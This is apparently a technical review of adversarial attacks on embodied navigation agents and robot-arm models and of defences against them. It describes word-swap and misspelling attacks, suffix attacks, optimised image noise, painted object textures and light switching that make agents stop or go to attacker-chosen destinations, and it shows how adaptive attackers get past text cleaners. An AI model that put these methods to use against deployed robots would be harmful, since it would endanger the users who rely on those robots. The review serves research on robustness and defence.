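| No mention of the attacker's task | No name, synonym or near-spelling of the target, and no phrases such as "ignore" or "instead" | "Put the bowl near the stove" |
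| Command preserved | Same action, object, relation and destination as the original | A misspelling that a reader would find suspicious |

The last test has three parts. In the first, a spelling corrector maps each damaged word to the closest word in the task's vocabulary, unless two words are equally close. A parser then extracts the action, object, spatial relation and destination, which must all match the original. In the second, the software compares the text with every command the robot accepts, and the original command must be the best match by a clear margin. In the third, a language model (Qwen3.5-8B-Instruct) must classify the edited text, with at least 80% confidence, as one that still specifies the same task.

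An instruction with a doubled letter in "stove" passes every test. "Put the cup on the stove" is short and readable and doesn't mention the plate, but it fails because it replaces the bowl with a cup. "Put the bowl on the stove, not the plate" keeps the task the same but fails because it names the attacker's destination.

The objection about meaning applies much less to these rules than to DR-Attacker's. "Stove" with a doubled letter can't mean a plate, so a robot that puts the bowl on the plate is wrong.

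The tests still don't show how a person would interpret the instruction. The spelling corrector has the task's vocabulary, and the language model receives the original command along with the edited one. Someone who reads only the edited text has neither advantage. The researchers used a separate set of human-labelled examples to adjust the language model's prompt and thresholds, but no person checks the instructions during the search.

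The tests also don't cover the last of Morris and colleagues' constraints, that the edited text shouldn't look suspicious. The limit of 12 characters is nearly half the length of "put the bowl on the stove", and a user who saw the edited text might correct it before the robot moved. The successful edits were usually only three or four characters, but even one misspelled word can stand out in a six-word command.

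Applying the tests to a navigator would take more work. Replacing "door" with "table" takes five character edits and leaves a readable sentence. An untargeted attack has no chosen destination for the software to look for, so the swap passes the first three tests and fails only on preservation. But the software checks preservation against a short list of commands with one object and one destination each, while R2R has more than 21,000 instructions, most of which describe several moves. A language model could compare two long instructions, but it would also need a view of the building to determine whether a changed landmark leads somewhere else.

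## How are objectives set when the attack changes what the agent sees?

An attack on the camera images doesn't change the instruction, which still describes the same route. If a person could still find the way with the altered view, a navigator that ends up elsewhere has made a mistake. However, the attacker still needs a substitute for the class probability.

### Two early attacks

In embodied question answering, an agent explores a simulated house to answer a question such as "What is the color of the car?" Each question has one correct answer, which *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses as a label. As in an attack on a classifier, the attacker minimises P(y | H), the probability of the correct answer y given the agent's recent views H. The attacker uses gradients to find the three views that contributed most to the answer, then repaints the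 objects visible in them. For targets ten steps away, accuracy fell from 50.2% to 6.2%, compared with 16% to 17% under two older attacks designed for single scenes.

For the agent's movements, Liu and colleagues chose stopping as the behaviour to induce and optimised the textures to cause it. When the target was 50 steps away, the agent's average progress towards it fell by 95%.

Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Attack*, attacked agents that receive a target's coordinates but no written instruction. They computed one noise pattern and added it to every frame of every episode. They had access to the agents' gradients and compared three attack objectives.

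The first is the pseudo-label objective, which lowers the probability of the action the agent would normally prefer. The second weights each action by the reward that follows it. The third requires only a flag g, which is 1 if a run reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. In a run of T steps, the action at step t gets the weight

$$g \times \gamma^{\,T-t}$$

where γ is slightly below 1. Each update makes the actions in successful runs less likely, especially the last ones, and ignores the failed runs.

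The table shows success rates for agents with depth cameras, which measure the distance to surfaces. Habitat-test, Gibson and MP3D are collections of simulated buildings. The number of runs is how many the attacker used to compute the noise.

| Objective | Habitat-test, 5 runs | Habitat-test, 15 runs | Gibson, 5 runs | MP3D, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93% | 93% | 92% | 80% |
| Pseudo-label | 48% | 49% | 44% | 4% |
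| Reward | 49% | 16% | 9% | 2% |
| Reached-goal flag | 49% | 47% | 5% | 1% |

On Gibson, the two objectives based on outcomes did far more damage than the pseudo-label. On Habitat-test, all three did equal damage until the attacker had more runs, and then only the reward version improved. Ying and colleagues computed the pseudo-label noise on images from normal runs, but they computed the noise for the other two objectives on images from runs already under attack. Some of the gap on Gibson may therefore come from using more relevant images rather than from the objective.

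### How AdvNav scores a noise pattern

AdvNav, from July 2026, is a gradient-free attack on navigators that follow R2R instructions. It adds Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics, to the navigator's views. The result looks like haze or dust on the lens. The pattern stays the same throughout a run, but the search starts again for each instruction.

Li and Jiang take three measurements from every run. The trajectory score compares the final metrics with those of the normal run:

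$$G = \lambda\,\mathrm{Norm}(\Delta \mathrm{NE}) - (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Norm}(\Delta \mathrm{SPL})$$

Δ is a metric's value under attack minus its normal value. Norm puts the two metrics on a similar scale, and a λ of 0.5 weights them equally. G rises when the navigator stops farther from the goal or takes a less efficient route.

The action score adds up how close the navigator came to a wrong choice at each step:

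$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_t^{\text{sec}} - z_t^{\text{opt}}\right)$$

Here z^opt is the probability of the reference action and z^sec is the probability of the most likely wrong action. The third measurement is 1 if the navigator left the reference path and 0 otherwise.

G alone provides too little information to guide the search. Like other outcome measures, it misses near-failures and is often close to all or nothing on R2R's short routes. In early rounds, most patterns may score zero, leaving no basis for choosing which one to develop.

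In the invented example below, the navigator takes the correct three-move route every time. The middle columns show the reference action's lead over the most likely wrong action.

| Noise | Lead at step 1 | Lead at step 2 | Lead at step 3 | G | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0 | −2.24 |
| Pattern A | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0 | −2.16 |
| Pattern B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0 | −1.51 |
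| Pattern C | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 | −1.30 |

R ranks B and C as more promising than A, which G can't do. But it also ranks C above B, even though B almost causes a wrong turn at step 2 and C doesn't come close to causing one at any step. A sum over steps treats several moderate shifts like one large shift, and the largest single shift may better predict which pattern will succeed next.

The search keeps a base pattern and tests ten candidates per round, each of which adds a new pattern to the base or subtracts one from it. It scores a candidate by its improvement in G if the navigator leaves the reference path, and by its improvement in R otherwise. R is therefore used only while the navigator is on the path, where every step has a reference action.

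The search ranks any improving candidate that causes a deviation above all those that don't, and the best candidate becomes the new base. If none improves on the old base, the search keeps it and switches between adding and subtracting. It then creates the next generation by mixing and randomly altering the settings of the two highest-ranked patterns. The search runs for up to 20 rounds. Attacks averaged 6.77 rounds of about 32 seconds each, or roughly 68 runs and under four minutes per instruction.

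### How often AdvNav succeeded

Li and Jiang attacked HAMT on all 2,349 val-unseen instructions and MapGPT on 165 of them. MapGPT ran on two language models. For comparison, they tuned three simpler changes to the images: a brightness shift, a black patch in the best position, and Gaussian noise, which alters every pixel independently. The table shows attack success rates among episodes that the navigator normally completes.

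| Change to the images | HAMT | MapGPT, Qwen3-VL | MapGPT, GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7.67% | 48.60% | 55.26% |
| Black patch | 38.74% | 17.78% | 27.40% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.10% | 58.76% | 76.92% |
| AdvNav | 49.70% | 65.96% | 87.30% |

AdvNav cut HAMT's SPL from 57.7% to 29.4% and increased its average stopping distance from the goal from 3.94 to 6.05 metres. MapGPT's SPL fell from 61.1% to 18.0% with Qwen3-VL and from 39.9% to 4.7% with GPT-4V. In one building, AdvNav made every HAMT run fail, but all four rates for that building are multiples of one-sixth, so the result may be based on only six episodes.

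The black patch was the most effective simple attack on HAMT and the least effective on MapGPT. A test with only one kind of image damage could therefore make either navigator look more robust.

Ordinary image corruption shows a similar pattern for HAMT. *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* (2025) reports that HAMT's success rate was 62.6% in low light and 51.7% under speckle noise. *FlowDec* (2026) found that brightness and blur do little harm to navigators in continuous space, while fog and snow do a lot, and attributes the difference to what the training images contained. Haze-like noise may therefore do considerable damage even without optimisation.

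### Which score did the work?

Li and Jiang also tested AdvNav with parts removed. They don't state how many episodes they used, but the reported rates fit 94 normally completed episodes, so the counts in the last column assume that number.

| Version | Attack success rate | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, without any feedback | 23.40% | 22 |
| Trajectory score only | 30.85% | 29 |
| Action score only | 45.74% | 43 |
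| Both scores, without building on earlier rounds | 26.60% | 25 |
| Both scores, with one fixed noise structure | 38.30% | 36 |
| Complete method | 47.87% | 45 |

The step-level score accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect. Adding the trajectory score made only two more episodes fail, although it also lowered SPL from 29.4% to 26.0%. The reverse happened on Gibson, where objectives based on outcomes were much stronger than the pseudo-label. Ying and colleagues could follow gradients, so they could work out how to change every pixel even from a coarse outcome. A search without gradients has to compare complete runs, so it needs a score that differs between them.

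Both scores barely helped when the search could not build on earlier rounds, adding only three failures to those from random search. But building on earlier rounds also adds patterns together, which may simply make the noise stronger. Li and Jiang cap the change to each pixel without reporting the cap, and they didn't test random patterns accumulated to the same strength. Their comparison therefore can't show whether the improvement came from better guidance or stronger noise.

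### How much does this black-box attacker know?

Li and Jiang's attacker is black-box only in that it doesn't use gradients. It needs the action probabilities, the goal's location, the reference actions for R, and the reference path for the indicator. Few attackers would have all of these outside a research dataset. The paper also doesn't explain how to read the probabilities of candidate moves from GPT-4V, which outsiders can use only through OpenAI's service.

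An attacker might not need the annotated path or the goal. The navigator's choices in a normal run could serve as pseudo-labels, and leaving that route could count as a deviation. The attack success rate covers only episodes that the navigator normally completes, so its usual route would often match the reference path. The action score alone caused 43 of the 45 failures, so removing G might weaken the attack only slightly. No one has tested this version, and it would still need action probabilities.

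*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an attack on robot arms that searches for a pattern to put on a sphere in the robot's workspace. The attacker sees only the model's outputs. The objective rewards both task failure and deviation from the robot's normal sequence of actions. It needs no annotated path, but a person or an automated check must still judge whether the task failed.

### Painting an object to choose the destination

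AdvNav's attacker has to alter the images inside the navigator's software or put something on the lens. An attacker can avoid both by changing an object in the building. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) did this with patches whose texture and opacity were learned, against agents that search for a given type of object. In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) changed the whole surface of an object to make HAMT stop early or follow a path they chose.

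The attack is targeted, so the attacker supplies the labels. Suppose the attacker wants the navigator to reach a sofa and then walk to the bathroom. The path from the sofa to the bathroom, including the final stop, becomes a sequence of correct answers v̂₀, v̂₁ and so on. The loss is

$$-\sum_{t} \ln \pi\left(\hat v_t \mid \text{instruction},\ \text{path so far},\ \text{views so far}\right)$$

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the navigator follows the entire path. The loss doesn't contain the user's goal.

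Yang and colleagues compute the alteration to an object's surface with a differentiable renderer, a program that draws the scene and calculates how each colour on the surface affects the image. Gradients pass from the loss back through the navigation agent, HAMT, and the image to the surface. The attacker needs HAMT's parameters and a 3D model of the building. No colour value may change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit loose enough that the alteration is still visible.

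The attacker doesn't know the user's instruction in advance, so Yang and colleagues optimise each texture on several existing instructions whose routes pass the object. They then test it on one new instruction with a new route to the object. They built 273 such cases from R2R, covering 68 objects in 39 buildings, according to the paper's supplementary material. The buildings were familiar to HAMT, and each object filled at least 40% of one of the 36 images in a panorama. The attacker's destination was at least 3 metres from the original destination.

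The table shows results on the new instructions from R2R and on 254 cases from RxR, which has longer routes. Yang and colleagues optimised separate textures for stopping and redirection, and the last three rows are for redirection.

| What HAMT does | R2R, normal | R2R, attacked | RxR, normal | RxR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the object | 1.0% | 76.0% | 14.2% | 25.2% |
| Ends at the attacker's destination | 3.7% | 21.6% | 5.5% | 20.5% |
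| Comes within 3 metres of it at any time | 11.4% | 38.5% | 35.4% | 78.7% |
| Reaches the user's goal | 82.4% | 53.8% | 59.1% | 25.6% |

Redirecting the agent takes several wrong decisions, whereas making it stop takes only one, which explains much of the gap on R2R. On RxR, most attacked runs passed the attacker's destination but few ended there. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on long routes had made HAMT less likely to stop early.

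Redirection on R2R lowered the navigator's performance on the user's task by 28.6 points but raised the rate at which it reached the attacker's destination by only 18 points. Many of the extra failures must have ended somewhere that neither the user nor the attacker wanted. Yang and colleagues didn't test random textures, a comparison that could show how much of the drop comes from an odd-looking object. A random texture would be unlikely to lead the navigator to the attacker's destination, so arrivals there are better evidence of deliberate control.

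These rates apply once the navigator reaches the object. Yang and colleagues moved HAMT along the correct route to that point and only then let it choose. A navigator that took another route might never see the object.

The objective also has to cover later views of the object. On a sample of 147 cases, a texture optimised from the first viewpoint alone sent HAMT to the chosen destination 4.1% of the time, about the same as its normal rate in the full test. Adding the next two viewpoints raised this to 19.0%. Doubling the length of the optimisation raised it further, to 26.5%, so the main results understate what an attacker could achieve by optimising for longer. The attack worked better on larger objects, and whether the instruction mentioned the object made no detectable difference.

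### Changing the lights

In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) control only the brightness of one light that illuminates the whole scene. They attack SPOC, which learned by imitating shortest paths, and FLaRe, which is SPOC trained further with reinforcement learning. The instructions tell the agent to find an object, fetch one or visit every room, but don't describe a route.

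In the static mode, the brightness stays the same for the whole run. If d_t is the distance to the goal at step t of a run with T steps, the attacker maximises

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T}\, d_t$$

Later steps are weighted more heavily, by t/T, because an agent can often correct an early mistake. Each round of the search tries a slightly brighter and a slightly darker setting and usually moves towards the one with the larger J. The search ends when a run fails.

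J also grows with the length of the run. An agent that stays 4 metres from the goal for 10 steps scores 22, while one that stays 2 metres away for 40 steps scores 41. Counting length may help the search, since J only has to compare runs that still succeed, and a long detour is a sign that the agent is navigating poorly.

The dynamic mode starts from the brightness that the static search found and switches the light on and off during the run. At each step, the attacker simulates the agent's next move with and without a switch and measures the angle between the agent's heading and a straight line to the goal. If switching would make that angle larger, the attacker switches. This step-level surrogate requires the goal and the agent's position and heading, but not action probabilities. It also ignores walls, so if the only door is behind the agent, the rule would encourage the correct move, which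 is to turn away from the goal.

The table shows attack success rates. "Wall textures" refers to a genetic search over wall patterns. Random switching uses the same number of switches as chosen switching.

| Agent and task | One random brightness | Wall textures | Static search | Static, random switching | Static, chosen switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find object | 23.2% | 54.9% | 60.4% | 85.8% | 96.2% |
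| SPOC, fetch | 75.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, visit rooms | 23.8% | 50.6% | 52.4% | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| FLaRe, find object | 12.2% | 37.6% | 47.3% | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| FLaRe, fetch | 17.3% | 54.0% | 68.8% | 74.3% | 93.6% |
| FLaRe, visit rooms | 15.1% | 45.5% | 57.5% | 70.1% | 74.8% |

The choice of score made only a modest difference. J did best in all five comparisons where the rate was below 100%. In four of those, using only the final distance lowered the rate by 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points, and removing the weights lowered it by 2.8 to 4.9 points. When the search has only one number to adjust, almost any sensible score will lead it to similar settings.

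The timing of the switches mattered more, but its effect varied by agent and task. Choosing when to switch beat switching at random by 19 points when FLaRe had to fetch an object, and by about one point when SPOC had to visit rooms. The highest rates depend on allowing unlimited switches. With one to three switches, the rate for SPOC's object search was 63% to 65%, barely above the static attack. A light that may switch at any step is hardly typical of a home, although Li and colleagues present the attack as a test of everyday lighting. "Off" also means zero brightness, so a person might struggle to navigate too.

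Even steady, unoptimised lighting can greatly reduce some navigators' success rates. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) reports that dimmer light cut the success rate of NaVid, which relies on colour images, from 22.4% to 10.0%. The success rate of CMA, which also has a depth camera, fell only from 18.8% to 17.4%.

### Would the agent have failed anyway?

The random-brightness baseline gets one try per episode, while the static search gets two new runs per round and stops at the first failure, so the search benefits from any randomness in the agent. Li and colleagues describe the agent as sampling its actions from probabilities, so it may complete an episode once and fail it the next time. If an agent has a 10% chance of failing an episode under normal light, it will fail at least once in ten runs 65% of the time.

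The reported rates suggest that the agents did vary. For SPOC's object search, the rates for random brightness, wall textures and static search can't all come from the same number of normally completed episodes; they fit 99, 102 and 106, respectively. AdvNav's tests on MapGPT with Qwen3-VL show the same inconsistency, with 107 normally completed episodes for the brightness attack and 97 for Gaussian noise.

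Rerunning each agent without an attack, as many times as the search ran it, would show how many failures happen by chance, but neither study reports such a test. Chance failures are less of a concern for AdvNav's results on HAMT, because the rates for all four attacks in each building are consistent with the same number of normally completed episodes.

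## Does training or filtering against attacks help?

A defender can train the navigator on attacked instructions, or clean up each instruction before the navigator reads it. Training against DR-Attacker improved navigation with ordinary instructions, but its developers didn't report how well the trained navigators resisted attack. Cleaning the text cut the success of redirection attacks on a robot-arm model from 95% to 7%, even though the attacker could adapt to the defence. That method relies on a short list of valid commands, and no such list exists for route descriptions.

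### Training as a game

Lin and colleagues treat adversarial training as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's reward is the navigator's reward with the sign reversed. If η is the navigator's policy, π the attacker's policy and r the navigator's reward, they write the game as

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\eta}\; r(\eta, \pi)$$

In this formula, the attacker commits to a strategy first and the navigator responds. After deployment, the order is reversed, because the navigator is fixed and the attacker can look for its weaknesses. The reward the navigator can then guarantee itself may be lower than the formula's value, but never higher. A navigator that copes with the attacker it trained against can therefore still fail against a new one.

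Lin and colleagues start with a navigator trained on ordinary instructions and an attacker trained to mislead it. They then alternate between training the navigator on the attacker's word swaps and training the attacker to find better swaps, keeping the other model frozen each time. They switch after 3,000 iterations on R2R and after 1,000 on NDH.

Suppose the instruction is "Walk past the sofa and stop by the table." A navigator that relies on "table" fails when the attacker replaces that word, so it learns to use the sofa as well. The attacker then gains more by replacing "sofa". Ideally, the navigator ends up using every available clue. But on NDH, this training stage lasts only 3,000 iterations. If the attacker and navigator share those iterations, there is time for only three turns, and the attacker adapts to the improved navigator once.

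The navigator also has an extra task, which is to name the attacked word at every step. In simplified notation, it gives attackable word j the probability

$$q_j = \operatorname{softmax}_j(w_j \cdot h)$$

where wⱼ represents the word and h is the navigator's internal state after it has processed the altered instruction and the current view. If the attacker replaced "door" and the navigator gives "door" a probability of 0.7, the loss is −log 0.7, or about 0.36. The software knows which word the attacker replaced, so nobody has to label the examples. But the candidates come from the original instruction, which a navigator under a real attack would not have. The task is therefore a training aid, not a ready-made attack detector.

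### Better navigation, but is it more robust?

After the game, Lin and colleagues trained the navigator for much longer on unattacked instructions. The table shows success rates on R2R after each stage, together with the published scores of EnvDrop, which has the same architecture.

| Navigator | Iterations in this stage | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 40,000 | 58.7% | 48.0% |
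| After adversarial training with word naming | 40,000 | 62.0% | 49.6% |
| After further training on unattacked instructions | 200,000 | 70.2% | 53.2% |
| Published EnvDrop | – | 62% | 52% |

About 70% of the improvement came in the last stage, in both seen and unseen buildings. The final agent had up to seven times as many training iterations as the base agent, and Lin and colleagues don't report results for a base agent given the same extra training without the attacks. EnvDrop's 52% suggests that the base agent was undertrained. The final agent beat EnvDrop by 8 points in seen buildings but by only about one in unseen ones. On the test set, its success rate was also one point higher (52% against 51%), but it stopped an average of 0.3 metres further from the goal.

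These scores appear to come from unaltered instructions. Lin and colleagues describe only the attack rows as results on altered instructions, and they compare the final agents with published navigators that had not been attacked. The gains therefore show that the agents navigate better, but not that they resist attacks.

Jiang and colleagues separate robustness from general performance with a performance retention score, the share of its normal performance that an agent keeps under a disturbance, averaged over several disturbances. On NDH, the base agent kept only half of its goal progress in unseen buildings under DR-Attacker when it was given just the last answer. If adversarial training makes navigators robust, that share should rise, but Lin and colleagues don't report it for the trained agent. On R2R, the attack lowered the success rate in unseen buildings by only 1.4 points, while training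 raised it by 5.2, so most of that gain can't come from undoing the attack's damage.

The direct evidence of robustness comes from example runs, where the trained navigator often names the attacked word correctly and attends to the words around it, while the untrained one distributes its attention more confusingly. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the trained navigator names the right word. The long final stage contained no attacks, so it might also have weakened any resistance the navigator had learned.

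A fair test would give the base agent as much extra training as the adversarially trained agent received, but on unattacked instructions, and then train a new attacker against each agent. If the adversarially trained agent kept a larger share of its normal performance under attack, adversarial training would have made it more robust.

### Does it matter which attack the navigator trains against?

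On NDH, when the navigator received only the last answer, adversarial training alone raised goal progress in unseen buildings from 3.88 to 3.90 metres and lowered it in seen buildings from 7.55 to 6.80 metres. Further training on unattacked instructions raised progress to 4.20 metres in unseen buildings and 7.66 metres in seen buildings.

When given the whole conversation, the final agent reached 4.18 metres in unseen buildings, compared with 3.15 for PREVALENT, an earlier navigator. But the base agent reached 3.72 metres without any adversarial training, which accounts for more than half of that lead.

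Lin and colleagues also trained navigators against the simpler attacks. The table shows how much goal progress changed from the base agent, averaged across the three kinds of supervision, with only the last answer as input.

| Training attack | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | −0.49 m | −0.09 m |
| One fixed swap | −0.28 m | −0.02 m |
| Word with the most attention | −0.14 m | −0.23 m |
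| Adapted PWWS | −0.41 m | −0.45 m |
| DR-Attacker, without word naming | +0.10 m | +0.13 m |
| DR-Attacker, with word naming | +0.25 m | +0.22 m |

Only training against DR-Attacker improved the average. The attack's strength can't explain this, because the attention-based attack did almost the same damage, yet training against it didn't improve the average. Training the agent to name the attacked word accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

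The DR-Attacker scores come from agents that had the final training on unattacked instructions, but Lin and colleagues don't make clear whether the other agents had it too. If they did, extra training alone can't explain the gain on NDH, since the agents trained on random swaps had the same amount and got worse. If they didn't, the fair comparison is with the DR-Attacker agent before that final stage. Under mixed supervision, that agent scored 6.80 metres in seen buildings and 3.90 in unseen ones, while the agent trained on random swaps scored 7.02 and 3.88, so DR-Attacker would have no clear advantage.

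### Perturbing numbers instead of words

During training, a defender can also disturb the numbers that represent the text inside the model instead of searching for harmful words. *Moment-based Adversarial Training for Embodied Language Comprehension* (Ishikawa and Sugiura, 2022) does this for ALFRED, a simulated benchmark of household tasks such as rinsing a mug and putting it in a coffee maker. The paper's model divides each task into subgoals, such as picking up the mug, and a separate controller carries them out.

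Recorded demonstrations provide the correct next subgoal, so the training loss has a label, as it would for a text classifier. The method adds a small perturbation δ to the embeddings of the instruction, the earlier subgoals and the robot's current state. It then adjusts δ seven times in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss. If g is the gradient of that loss, the method tracks two moving averages, or moments:

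$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad v_t = 0.999\,v_{t-1} + 0.001\,g_t^2$$

Each adjustment to the perturbation δ follows m divided by the square root of v, after both averages are corrected for their starting values. This smooths out gradients that change direction between adjustments. A cap keeps δ small. The model learns to predict the correct subgoal with and without δ, and to give similar probabilities in both cases.

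In unfamiliar rooms, the model completed 21.39% of the test tasks, compared with 20.27% for HLSM, the model it is based on. The difference is about 17 of the 1,529 test episodes. On the validation set, the gain was 0.11 percentage points, or one of 821 episodes. A version that perturbed only the subgoal predictor completed 21.84% of the test tasks, but 20.99% when it used an older update rule instead of the moment-based one.

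Perturbing the instruction contributed little. Without it, that version still scored 21.39%, whereas removing the perturbation of the robot's state lowered the score to 20.27%, the same as HLSM. As with DR-Attacker, the results show slightly better performance but don't measure robustness, because Ishikawa and Sugiura tested the model on the standard benchmark without an attack. The perturbed embeddings also don't have to correspond to real words, so resisting them might not help against an attacker who can only type text.

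Both training methods rely on ground truth, which is less of a problem for a defender than for an attacker because a developer already has the correct routes or subgoals for the training data.

### Adding a defensive prompt

Retraining isn't always possible when a navigator runs on a company's language model. Wen and colleagues instead added text to VELMA's prompt to refocus the model on the navigation task. In one version they told the model to think step by step, in another they asked it to plan before solving the problem, and in a third they gave it a role to play.

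Role-play worked best for the two trained navigators. The table shows task completion under the suffix made with Llama and how much of the lost performance the defence restored.

| Navigator and dataset | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, with role-play | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELMA-FT, Touchdown | 21.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 37% |
| VELMA-FT, Map2Seq | 38.5% | 3.8% | 21.4% | 51% |
| VELMA-RBL, Touchdown | 24.5% | 3.9% | 12.8% | 43% |
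| VELMA-RBL, Map2Seq | 42.5% | 11.4% | 29.0% | 57% |

The other two prompts recovered only 7% to 18% of the loss. The paper reports improvements relative to the attacked scores, which makes them look larger. For example, its 463% improvement for VELMA-FT is a rise from 3.8% to 21.4% on Map2Seq, though the text wrongly attributes this result to Touchdown.

Wen and colleagues don't report how the navigators perform with a defensive prompt and no attack. Role-play might improve ordinary navigation too, in which case part of the recovery doesn't come from countering the suffix. It could also make ordinary navigation worse, so that users would get poorer performance even when there is no attack.

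The attacker in these tests didn't adapt to the defence either, because the suffix was made before the defence existed. An attacker who knew the defensive prompt could include it while optimising a new suffix, so the reported recovery is best read as protection against the old one.

### Cleaning the instruction

Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran the stricter test, though on robot arms. They placed a text cleaner in front of the VLA model π0.5 and let the attacker search again, with every candidate instruction passing through the cleaner. The table shows the results on LIBERO-Goal.

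| Cleaning step | Attack success rate | Normal success retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 100% |
| Standardise variant Unicode characters | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| Remove extra spaces | 83.7% | 99.4% |
| Remove punctuation | 58.3% | 98.6% |
| Correct spelling | 31.8% | 96.9% |
| Replace with the nearest known command | 7.4% | 94.2% |

Most attacks still worked after cosmetic cleaning, because the attacker could switch to edits that the cleaner didn't change. Spelling correction stopped two-thirds of the attacks. The last method replaces the submitted text with the closest entry from a list of approved commands. If it picks the right entry, the model receives the same text as without an attack, so the attacks that still succeed probably make it pick the wrong one.

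With the protection, the robot loses about one in 17 of its normal successes. The scoring slightly overstates how well the defences work, because a case counts as a failed attack if a cleaner prevents the robot from doing either the user's task or the attacker's task when asked directly.

Mapping an instruction to the closest known command works for a LIBERO robot because it has only a few possible tasks, and "put the bowl on the stove" means the same thing each time. But the meaning of a route description depends on the building. In an unfamiliar house, the closest known instruction to "go past the piano and through the left door" might be "go past the piano and through the right door", written for a different house. The cleaner would then send the navigator through the wrong door, which is the kind of error it is meant to prevent. A longer list of known instructions wouldn't help if none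 of them described the building.

A delivery robot in one hospital could use a fixed list of destinations and plan its own routes. That would block many text attacks, but users could no longer choose the route. Spelling correction is easier to transfer to navigators, but it wouldn't catch DR-Attacker's swaps, which replace one correctly spelled word with another, such as "door" with "table".

### Defences tested on recent navigators

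Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed list with a language model that rewrites each instruction. Their Safeguard LLM is a compressed Llama 3.2, further trained to turn free-form text into instructions in the style of the RxR dataset. It runs once before each episode and is meant to remove unsafe text while keeping the user's intent. They also tried prompting OpenAI's o3 to do the same job. They tested these defences on ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid.

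This approach suits route descriptions better because it standardises the wording without limiting the possible routes. It also addresses the three navigators' sensitivity to unfamiliar writing styles. But the safeguard processes the instruction before the robot moves and has no view of the building, so it can't detect that a plausible "table" should have been "door".

The benchmark either places a misleading phrase before the user's instruction or inserts a malicious phrase into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. A safeguard that rewrites only the user's instruction would leave the system prompt unchanged. The phrases are also fixed, whereas in the redirection attacks the attacker searched again after each cleaner was in place. An adaptive attacker would look for text that survives the rewriting or causes the safeguard to introduce a mistake.

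Jiang and colleagues tested three ways of training ETPNav to handle damaged camera and depth images. The first adds corrupted images to the training data, either changing the fault from frame to frame or keeping one fault for a whole episode. In the second, a navigator trained this way teaches another to make the same decisions from corrupted images. The third trains only small added modules, with 1% to 3% as many weights as the model. The faults, which include blur, poor light and missing depth readings, imitate failing sensors, so resistance to them wouldn't guarantee resistance to noise optimised against the navigator. In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues found little research on defences against physical attacks such as patches, and suggested monitoring navigators while they run.

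*I2EDL* handles faulty instructions by asking the user about suspect words during the run, which worked better than asking at random moments. Asking during the run has an advantage over rewriting the text in advance, because the navigator can compare the instruction with what it sees. However, the tests used ready-made errors. An attacker who knew about the detector could focus on reversing directions, which the underlying models from Taioli and colleagues barely detect.
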